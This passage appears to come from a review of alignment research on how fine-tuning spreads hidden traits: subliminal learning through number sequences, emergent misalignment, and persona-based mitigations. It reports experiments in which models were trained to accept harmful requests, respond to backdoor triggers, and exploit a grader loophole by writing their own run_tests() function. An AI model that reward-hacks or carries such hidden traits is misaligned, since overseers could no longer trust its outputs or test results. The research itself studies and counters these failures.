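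In the three-weight network from the first section, suppose the owl output has gradient $(1, 0, 1)$ and the number output has gradient $(0, 1, 1)$. Training the teacher on owls moves its weights by $(0.1, 0, 0.1)$, which raises its owl output by 0.2 and, as a side effect, its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only on the number output. It can match the increase of 0.1 by moving its weights by $(0, 0.05, 0.05)$, which also raises its owl output by 0.05, so it gains a quarter of the teacher's preference through the third weight. A student with different starting weights might have an owl output with gradient $(1, 0, -1)$. The same step would match the numbers equally well but lower its owl output by 0.05.

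The proof doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, and it applies to networks that have never modelled a speaker. Cloud and colleagues showed this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a version with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. The student, which starts from the same weights, learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% by chance.

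*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer to the layers that both sets of outputs share. The paper argues that random noise works better than structured images in this experiment because noise excites more of the shared layers. It would be odd for noise to work best if transfer depended on what the inputs suggest about their source.

The theorem covers only the first step and doesn't give the size of the effect. Real students take thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. Kitkana and Arora checked whether the two gradients stay aligned in the digit network. The gradients' cosine similarity was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). When the researchers removed the small component of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched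 the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, the slight overlap between gradients accounts for practically all of the transfer.

Sharing weights is also not enough if the two tasks use them separately. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothes, then taught a teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals. A student network copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. Before testing the student, one can compute from gradients how much of the harmful change is visible through the digit outputs. That fraction was near zero in two small convolutional networks, which passed on almost none of the confusion. It was 0.11 in a narrow ordinary network, whose students made the confusion 41% as often as their teachers, and 0.73 in a simulated quantum network, whose students made it 95% as often. Four networks aren't many, but the confusion spread more where the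 fraction was higher, as the shared-parameter account predicts.

The proof is harder to apply to language models. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that a single step recovers the teacher's change poorly and that the student corrects its direction over many steps, which takes a lot of data. The theorem explains why transfer through meaningless text is possible, but it doesn't explain the 87% figure.

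### Which numbers carry the preference, and to which models

In an early explanation, Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that certain tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of an unrelated number such as 087. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that transfer persists without such pairs and traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next numbers. Training only on these positions preserves the effect, and leaving them out weakens it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that, on average, five tokens per sequence carried about 67% of the difference between a model prompted to love owls and a neutral one.

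The order of the numbers seems to matter much more in some models than in others. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) drew every number in the training answers at random, based only on how often the teacher chose it as a first number. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open family.

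A preference for certain numbers could still reflect a meaningful association. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. They reasoned that if such learned associations carried the preference, random noise in the weights should obscure them, and if accidental connections carried it, noise should add more of them. They added noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The effect on preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove accidental connections are the only carrier, but the increase is hard to explain if the numbers work mainly through their associations.

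The finding that transfer fails between different base models has exceptions. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of models that shared only some parts of their history. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows how many training runs met this criterion and the median gain in those runs, relative to a matched control.

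| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
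| One from Pythia, one from OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, even between model families, and the counts were far above chance. But it was usually much weaker than between copies of one model. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer across base models in their number experiments. A shared starting point therefore strongly aids transfer but is not required for it.

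Some of the signal must then be common to different models. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with only pre-training can decode subliminal signals in text generated by OLMo, and that OLMo can do the same with text from Qwen. Related experiments that use ordinary text instead of numbers show stronger transfer between families, but follow-up work has found faint traces of the preference in the wording of that text, so these experiments are weaker evidence about accidental overlap. The signal in the numbers probably has a large part that only a near-copy of the teacher can pick up and a small part that reflects associations most language models learn.

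### The same examples with different training settings

The 3% and 87% results came from training on the same kind of data from the same teacher. The 3% result used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, while the 87% result used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions that addition can use, and at rank 1 it can use only one.

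Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues argue that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when given 500,000 different examples. Penalizing large weight changes had a similar effect to lowering the rank, and made high-rank students acquire a preference they otherwise barely picked up.

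The proposed explanation is that the hidden preference corresponds to a simple change in the model. A student with few restrictions and few examples can fit the numbers by memorising them. If the training method restricts the student, or there are too many examples to memorise easily, the simple change becomes the easier way to fit the data, and the student acquires the preference as a result.

Like the breadth of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5, this result depends on the training method, which carries no information about the writer. A supporter of the inferred-context account can reply that the rank affects how well the student learns from the evidence. That may be true, but the account would then have to explain how training affects learning as well as how the model infers who is speaking.

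### Harmless examples and lost refusals

In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. This result distinguishes the two accounts fairly well. Careful and reckless assistants are about equally likely to give a helpful answer to a harmless question, so by the formula for speakers, such examples should hardly change the model's estimate of who is answering. But if complying and refusing depend on some of the same weights, thousands of examples of compliance could easily weaken refusal.

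The inferred-context account could still explain this, because a training set with no refusals might suggest a person who never refuses. But that would be a strange conclusion to draw, since nobody in the training set asks for anything dangerous.

In 2026, the evidence on whether harmless narrow training does damage varies by model. In Costa and Vicente's comparison, training on secure code lowered alignment scores only in the two Qwen models, and those scores measure general alignment, not refusal of dangerous requests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues only suspect that such training can damage safety by teaching ways of responding that carry over poorly to other subjects. Developers therefore can't assume either that a new model will show the effect or that clean data are safe.

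### Why harm might spread more easily than it stays put

Subliminal learning shows that overlap can spread a trait. To explain emergent misalignment the same way, we also have to show why insecure code overlaps with hostility rather than, for example, an interest in gardening.

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) look for the answer in geometry, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Researchers often picture a feature, some property of the text that the network keeps track of, as a direction in the space of activations. A network tracks more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose training strengthens a feature by moving the activations a distance $\epsilon$ along its direction $d_a$. Another feature with direction $d_b$ then changes by

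$$\epsilon\, d_a \cdot d_b$$

In an example with invented numbers, the feature for insecure code points along $(1, 0)$, hostility along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and gardening along $(0, 1)$. A step of length 1 towards insecure code raises hostility by 0.6 and leaves gardening unchanged. On this explanation, emergent misalignment happens because harmful features lie close together, and training that strengthens one also strengthens those near it.

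A second argument is that training can produce a general change more easily than a narrow one. Suppose the training set contains only bad medical advice. A model that gives bad advice about everything would fit these examples, and so would a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. The second model has to detect medical questions and switch its behaviour, but the training set doesn't reward this extra work because it contains no other questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They obtained a narrowly misaligned model by penalizing departures from the original model's output probabilities.

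Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule to try to find a less harmful solution with an equally low loss. As they added more test questions, they found no large improvement in harmlessness at a similar training loss. They caution that their schedules may not have reached a different solution.

Keeping a model close to its starting point does not always limit the spread. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues did limit it, but Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty of a related kind increased covert transfer when they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect presumably depends on whether the penalty discourages the broad change or discourages only memorising, though neither paper settles this.

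### Distance from the training examples

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measure overlap using only the model before fine-tuning. They run that model on the training prompts and average its middle-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. They then record the activations for a new prompt and compute their distance from that average as one minus the cosine similarity. They claim that the fine-tuned model will behave worst on the prompts closest to the average.

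To test it, they collected 822 prompts from conversations with real chatbots, choosing ones that a model told to be evil could answer harmfully. They fine-tuned open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. (Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew.) Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the prompts' content doesn't explain the pattern.

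The correlation of −0.73 is strong, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. They also show results from the best layer for each model, though the pattern appears in many layers. For the three advice datasets, prompts that left the model more freedom in how to answer also tended to lie closer to the training data. That freedom might explain part of the correlation for those datasets, but not for insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

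Li and colleagues then changed the format of the examples while keeping the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the advice, and insecure code as answers to someone asking for help. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and the change in format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The test questions are also in an advice-like format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that answer length, an even more superficial feature, largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

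The paper also argues against the idea that a fine-tuned model has acquired an evil persona. The researchers made the original models behave badly in two other ways, by telling them to be evil in a system prompt and by putting eight examples of evil answers in the context. They then measured the same correlation on 2,000 unselected prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
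|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The averages support this conclusion, but Olmo is an exception, since telling it to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning it. The comparison is also evidence only against a persona that is active everywhere. A persona that the model adopts mainly when the input resembles the training data would also produce the downward trend, and the persona selection model can accommodate such a persona.

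They also argue that different datasets don't always change the model's internals in similar ways. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each fine-tuned model. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%. If the medical and insecure-code datasets had taught the model to adopt the same malicious persona, one would expect the internal changes to be more similar.

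The distance measure works for prompts that differ in meaning but not for prompts that mean the same, and Li and colleagues don't know why. When they added random tokens to a question or paraphrased it, the answers often became much more or less evil, and distance barely predicted the change. A direction they fitted to the evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

### Restricting which weights may change

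If behaviour spreads through shared weights, a developer should be able to contain it by keeping some weights out of the training. Gradient routing, which Cloud and a different group of colleagues introduced in 2024, does this. The developer labels the training examples and decides which weights each label may change, and the program sets the gradient to zero for all the other weights. In the three-weight network, blocking the third weight while training on $x$ leaves an update of $(0.1, 0, 0)$. The output on $x$ still rises, by 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the output on $x'$ doesn't change.

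The developer can also reserve a region of the network for something unwanted and delete that region afterwards. Selective gradient masking, a variant that Shilov and colleagues described in 2025, removes a field of knowledge such as biology from a language model this way. Kitkana and Arora used a related method in their experiment on digits. They removed one direction from each update rather than protecting particular weights.

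These methods require knowing in advance what to contain. Kitkana and Arora could compute the direction to remove because they had labelled digits to test on, and they point out that a developer usually won't have the equivalent. With subliminal data, nobody would know which examples to label. The success of these methods also doesn't settle the dispute, because a model would store an inferred speaker in its weights too, and blocking the right weights should stop the spread on either account.

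### Whether overlap is inference by another name

The main objection to all this evidence is that inputs can overlap inside the model because they suggest the same speaker, as discussed in the first section. In that case, measuring overlap would detect the model's inference about the speaker without ruling it out.

Even the number sequences are open to this objection. The teacher's prompt made some numbers slightly more probable, though the sequences look meaningless to people, and the student starts with the same probabilities as the teacher. Suppose each sequence is 1% more probable from an owl-lover than from a neutral speaker. After 10,000 independent sequences, the evidence favours the owl-lover by a factor of $1.01^{10000}$, or about $10^{43}$. An ideal reasoner who knew the model's own probabilities would be almost certain that the hidden speaker was an owl-lover.

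One could say that the student works out the teacher's missing system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the prompt in place, the teacher's output no longer passed on the preference. Subliminal learning also failed for four animals whose vectors didn't make the original model prefer them.

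In a similar result from Nief and colleagues, students fine-tuned under a system prompt that names the assistant, as Qwen or Claude, tended to acquire the preference more strongly than students fine-tuned under a gibberish prompt. With "Claude" in the prompt, a student gave wolves as its answer up to 76% of the time, compared with at most about 11% with gibberish and 9% before training. In students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, switching off the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The student may attach the preference to whoever the prompt says it is, or the name may just be a distinctive token that is easy to attach things to.

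There are good reasons not to accept this reading fully. The digit network shows the same kind of transfer and has no speakers to infer. Blank and colleagues found that students also learn random steering vectors, which correspond to no trait. Hadley and Gultepe steered their teachers at a particular layer, and the students' activations changed most clearly at that layer. The steered layer is part of the network's internals and has nothing to do with anyone's character. (Their prompted teachers, unlike those of Blank and colleagues, didn't leave a steering vector in the student, so this part of the evidence may depend on the model.) Reading the numbers also didn't reveal the trait, although an ideal reasoner could have found it there.

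The objection is harder to answer for emergent misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues can say that harmful features lie close together, but that is probably because the same people in the pre-training text had several harmful traits at once. A similar objection applies to the argument from easy solutions. Penalising the squared size of a change is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that small changes are more probable. So "the general solution is easier to reach" and "a broad villain was more probable to begin with" could describe the same preference, acquired in pre-training.

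The change of format is the best attempt so far to separate the effects of overlap from those of character. Training on bad medical advice spreads less when the advice is inside a Python function, even though the advice is just as bad. To explain this by inferred context, one would have to argue that a person who writes false medical rules into a program seems less malicious than one who tells them to a patient. That is possible, since the programmer might just be careless, but one could find a similar explanation for the opposite result.

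## The mixed account: a default persona shared across contexts

The Persona Hierarchy Model, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in October 2026, combines parts of both accounts. As in the inferred-context account, the prompt determines which persona the model adopts. But the personas share a component, the default persona, which influences the model's answers in every context. A prompt such as "You are a counselor" adds a local persona on top of it. Training a habit in a context close to the default mostly changes the default persona, so the habit spreads, whereas training it in a distant context mostly changes the local persona, so the habit stays in that context.

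In a toy version with invented numbers, the log-odds that an answer mentions goblins are the sum of a shared part and a local part. They start at −5 under every prompt, a probability of 0.7%. Training under one prompt raises them by 6 there, to a probability of 73%. The probability under every other prompt rises to 50% if 5 of those 6 units went into the shared part, but only to 1.8% if 1 did.

Zhao and colleagues first looked at whether a model's default habits survive a contrary instruction. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to accept harmful requests when there was no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut the rate to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under that prompt. The original model accepted only 76.1% of harmful requests when a prompt told it to accept everything. So the default still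 has some influence in other contexts. I wouldn't be surprised to see this in any model that follows instructions imperfectly, though, so the experiment motivates the theory more than it tests it.

### Distance from the default and narrowness

Let $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ be the rate of a behaviour under prompt $s$ after training under prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$. Narrowness, which the first section introduced, is then

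$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|} \sum_{s \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

where $S_{\text{off}}$ contains the other test prompts, except any that ask for the behaviour. A habit that the model barely learned would also have a narrowness near zero, so the number only means much alongside the rates themselves.

To measure how far a prompt is from the default, Zhao and colleagues place it before each of 10,000 texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They record the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ for the last token of each input and take the average:

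$$\mu_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(s, x_i)$$

They call this average the persona vector of the prompt. Averaging over so many texts removes most of what is particular to any one of them. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for the default prompt, averaged over a band of middle layers. They compute the distance before any fine-tuning, so it can serve as a forecast.

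In the main study, Zhao and colleagues trained models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins (the dataset was inspired by an OpenAI chatbot that kept bringing them up), reasoning briefly about maths problems, praising users who propose an answer, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. They trained a separate model for each combination of behaviour, system prompt and base model. With 15 system prompts and two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this makes 120 fine-tuned models. Some of the prompts describe a character, such as an angel, a secretary or an amnesiac, and one is a string of random tokens.

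Habits learned further from the default were narrower. The Pearson correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, but the results and the theory both concern distance. Correlations of that size would account for about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. The rank-based Spearman correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for some of the strength of the Pearson correlations.

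How far a habit spreads can depend heavily on the training prompt. After Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When it learned the habit under one of three other prompts instead, the averages were 64% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

### Which tokens carry the habit

The input to a chat model contains, in order, the system prompt, a short header that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and another header that opens the assistant's turn. The assistant header is the same in every context. If the theory is right, broad habits might depend on this header and narrow ones on the system prompt.

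Zhao and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model on an input and, at one layer, replaced its activations at certain tokens with the original model's activations on the same input. If this makes the behaviour rarer, the replaced activations were contributing to it.

For goblins, patching the system prompt and user header sharply reduced the narrow habits, while patching the assistant header did little. The broad habit learned under the helpful-assistant prompt depended more on the assistant header than on the system prompt and user header. For reward hacking, patching the assistant header had the larger effect in most models, but the effect of patching the system prompt grew as the habit became narrower. The effects were largest in the middle layers. In the helpful-assistant model, for example, patching the assistant header at layer 16 reduced reward hacking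 from 72% to 46%.

This is good evidence that broad and narrow habits work differently inside the model, but it isn't clear that the difference concerns personas. A language model computes each token's activation from that token and everything before it, so the activations at the assistant header can contain information from the system prompt as well as anything the contexts share. Another, plainer explanation is that every input contains the assistant header, so a change in how the network processes it will affect every input, whereas a change in how it processes the words "Be an angel" will affect only inputs with those words. Zhao and colleagues write only that these positions may carry the influence of the two kinds of persona.

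### Moving a prompt towards the default

A correlation could arise because distant prompts differ from the default in some other way, such as length. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to change the distance.

One experiment trained a model on one behaviour with no system prompt, then on a second behaviour under a different prompt. Averaged over three prompts, the earlier training made the second behaviour broader in every pair. For instance, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4 when the model had already learned to mention goblins.

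The drop was much larger when both stages taught the same behaviour, from 63.5 to 4.8 points for goblins. Some of this drop is trivial, since the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its answers under other prompts before the second stage began. The second stage then raised that rate to 68.0%, whereas the same training without a first stage left it at 0.4%. But a rate near 50% is easier to move than a rate near zero, so I put more weight on the pairs with different behaviours.

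In a more direct experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the distance on purpose. They trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a persona prompt as it would with no system prompt, then taught it a behaviour under that persona prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, it fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 under a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor, and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a prompt describing a competitive person. A value of −0.1 means the model cheated about as often under the other prompts as under the training prompt.

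They also trained the model with the mentor prompt to imitate other personas instead of the default. The table gives the distance after this first stage and the narrowness of each behaviour learned afterwards.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
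| Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

For all three behaviours, narrowness is smallest where distance is smallest, as the theory predicts. However, the goblin column is a problem for the theory, because imitating the default removed 94% of the distance and the goblin habit still had a narrowness of 51.3 points. Something other than distance must be keeping the habit narrow, perhaps the words of the prompt, which the model still receives.

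The last row is a control, because neither the echo nor the amnesiac has anything to do with the mentor prompt. The distance hardly changed, yet sycophancy became 9 points broader and reward hacking 7.5 points narrower. Irrelevant training can evidently shift these numbers by that much, so smaller differences between rows are weak evidence.

Another worry is that the first stage teaches the model to ignore the system prompt, because the model learns to answer the same way with and without it. It would then be unsurprising if the model failed to tie a new habit to that prompt, whatever its personas are like.

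### Preserving the default persona

Zhao and colleagues also did the reverse, holding the default persona in place while the model learned a habit elsewhere. Their method, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are the same.

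Let $f_0$ be the original model, $f_\theta$ the model in training and $s_\emptyset$ the default prompt. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

The logarithm term trains the model to show the behaviour under the training prompt. The KL term penalises the model if its answers under the default prompt drift from the original ones. The loss includes no other prompts.

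Zhao and colleagues tried this with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, a prompt that normally lets habits spread widely. The table shows the rate of each behaviour in percent.

| Model and method | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary training | 56.0 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen, PPR | 61.0 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
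| Llama, ordinary training | 60.1 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama, PPR | 64.0 | 6.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |

The habits became rare even under prompts that the penalty was not applied to, and the model still learned them about as well as before under the training prompt. Mixing the original model's own default answers into the training data worked about as well. The theory predicts this if all those prompts draw on the default persona.

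Ordinary learning from contrasting examples would also produce roughly this result. Training on narrow data doesn't reward a model for detecting the training context, as the previous section explained, but adding examples of normal behaviour without the prompt does. The model can then learn to mention goblins in response to one particular sentence, with no character involved.

An experiment with backdoors suggests that this happens. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, each under a fixed trigger, then asked general questions outside finance. Under ordinary training, misaligned answers had a narrowness of 39.3 points when the trigger described a homunculus, but only 8.2 when it was "The session number is 849172." With PPR, the figures were 58.7 and 65.4. Ordinary training therefore confined the habit much better to a character than to a number,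 which favours the persona view. But PPR confined it to the number at least as well as to the character, even though a session number doesn't obviously describe a persona.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems from the website LeetCode. The grader had a loophole. It called a function named `run_tests()` and gave full marks if the model had written its own version of that function and the code ran without an error. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

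Here PPR reverses the order of the two models in the KL term and gives it a small weight $w$, set to 0.05:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPR}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{tr}}) + w\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x) \,\|\, f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

The order matters because the reversed term more heavily penalizes answers that the original model almost never gave. Suppose the probability of an exploit was 0.1% in the original model and is 50% now. With natural logarithms and only two possible answers, the reversed term is about 2.76, compared with 0.69 for the order in the supervised loss.

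Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward for the same answers that the model is learning to improve (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues compared PPR with this policy KL penalty and with inoculation prompting. They trained on a prompt that describes an expert programmer, except for inoculation prompting, which used a training prompt that asks for the exploit. They tested on the expert programmer prompt and three others, including one that forbids hacking. The accuracy column is a plain average over the four test prompts.

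| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Reward hacking across prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 0 |
| Standard GRPO | 44.0 | 41.8 to 54.7 |
| Policy KL | 40.3 | 0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 23.3 to 45.1 |
| PPR | 44.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

PPR almost eliminated hacking and kept the gain in accuracy. The policy KL penalty also eliminated hacking, but it prevented most of the useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar loss in a different setting, where strengthening such a penalty cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. The hacking result is much firmer than the accuracy result. Each figure comes from three training runs and 150 test problems, and the accuracy of standard GRPO had a standard deviation of up to 6 points across runs, more than the gap between PPR and the policy KL penalty.

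The measure of hacking misses exploit attempts in correct answers, because it counts only answers that contain the exploit and fail to solve the problem. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) counts all exploit attempts on LeetCode problems. In one of its training conditions, the model attempted the exploit in 90% to 99% of answers at every level of difficulty, although the stricter measure was about 30 points lower on the easiest third of the problems than on the hardest. The stricter measure may also have missed attempts under standard GRPO in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Under the programmer prompt, 45.4% of answers were correct and 49.8% were hacks, so nearly all the wrong answers contained the exploit, and probably many of the correct ones did too. This doesn't undermine the result for PPR, because more than half of its answers were wrong and almost none of those contained the exploit.

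Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, which I find harder to reconcile with the theory. In supervised training, PPR confined a habit to that prompt and left it strong there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR makes the exploit so rare that the model seldom tries it during reinforcement learning, and so never receives a reward for it. That seems likely, but if so, the habit never formed, and the experiment offers little evidence about why an established habit would spread or stay confined to one prompt.

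A method that makes no reference to personas gets a similar result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a KL penalty applied only to the model's predictions of the prompt tokens. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was equal or better. The paper attributes the effect to how the model represents the task.

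### Does the persona vector measure a persona?

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe. Its persona vectors don't have to correspond to such a pattern. Each is the model's average internal state when a prompt is placed before web texts, so a prompt of random tokens produces a vector just as a prompt describing an angel does. By contrast, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built the role vectors in *The Assistant Axis* from answers that a second model had judged to be in character.

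If the vector measures only the similarity of internal states, the shared-parameter account predicts the main correlation without any help from personas. Take one layer that turns an activation $h$ into $hW$. To move the output in a direction $g$, a training step changes the weights by $\Delta W = \eta\, h^\top g$. For another input with activation $h'$, the output then changes by

$$h' \Delta W = \eta\, (h' \cdot h)\, g$$

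The more closely $h'$ points in the same direction as $h$, the more of the change carries over, and cosine distance measures exactly that.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) use a linear argument of this kind in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained small open models on good advice, such as telling researchers to share their data, and the models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Depending on the model, the rate of misaligned answers on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while results on general alignment tests changed little. A malicious persona is a poor explanation, because nothing in the training data was malicious. But the two kinds of question had very similar activations in the original models. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training by subtracting the average activation of the privacy questions,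 misalignment fell substantially in most settings. The models still learned the training answers, though not quite as well.

In the argument against personas described in the previous section, Li and colleagues used nearly the same distance measurement as Zhao and colleagues. The main difference is that Li and colleagues measured from the training data, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured from the default prompt. I don't think the measurement itself can favour either side.

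The linear argument can explain why closer prompts share more, but it doesn't explain how much they share, and neither does the Persona Hierarchy Model. The mentor prompt's distance from the default is only 0.0221, a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Taken literally, the formula implies that nearly all of the goblin habit should have spread, but its narrowness was 61.9 points. Average activations share a large component that pushes every similarity close to 1, so training must depend on the small part that differs.

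One could distinguish the two readings by training under prompts equally distant from the default, some describing a character and others containing only formatting rules or random tokens. Habits learned under the character prompts should be narrower than those learned under the other prompts if the persona matters, but equally broad if only the similarity of internal states matters.

The evidence so far also comes from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning results come only from the smaller one. Every experiment used a fixed system prompt as the context. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a context can also build up over a conversation or come from a document, and that they don't know whether distance would matter in the same way in those cases. The correlation is also stronger for some behaviours than for others. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance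 only to rank training prompts by how narrow a habit is likely to be, not to estimate how often the habit will appear elsewhere.

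## Whether changing the prompt changes what is learned

On the inferred-context account, a developer should be able to change what a model learns by changing only the training prompts, not the answers. The class request in the insecure-code experiments was an early hint of this. In October 2025, two groups turned the idea into a general method called inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request for testing. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked with small open models. Both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

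### Spanish answers in capital letters

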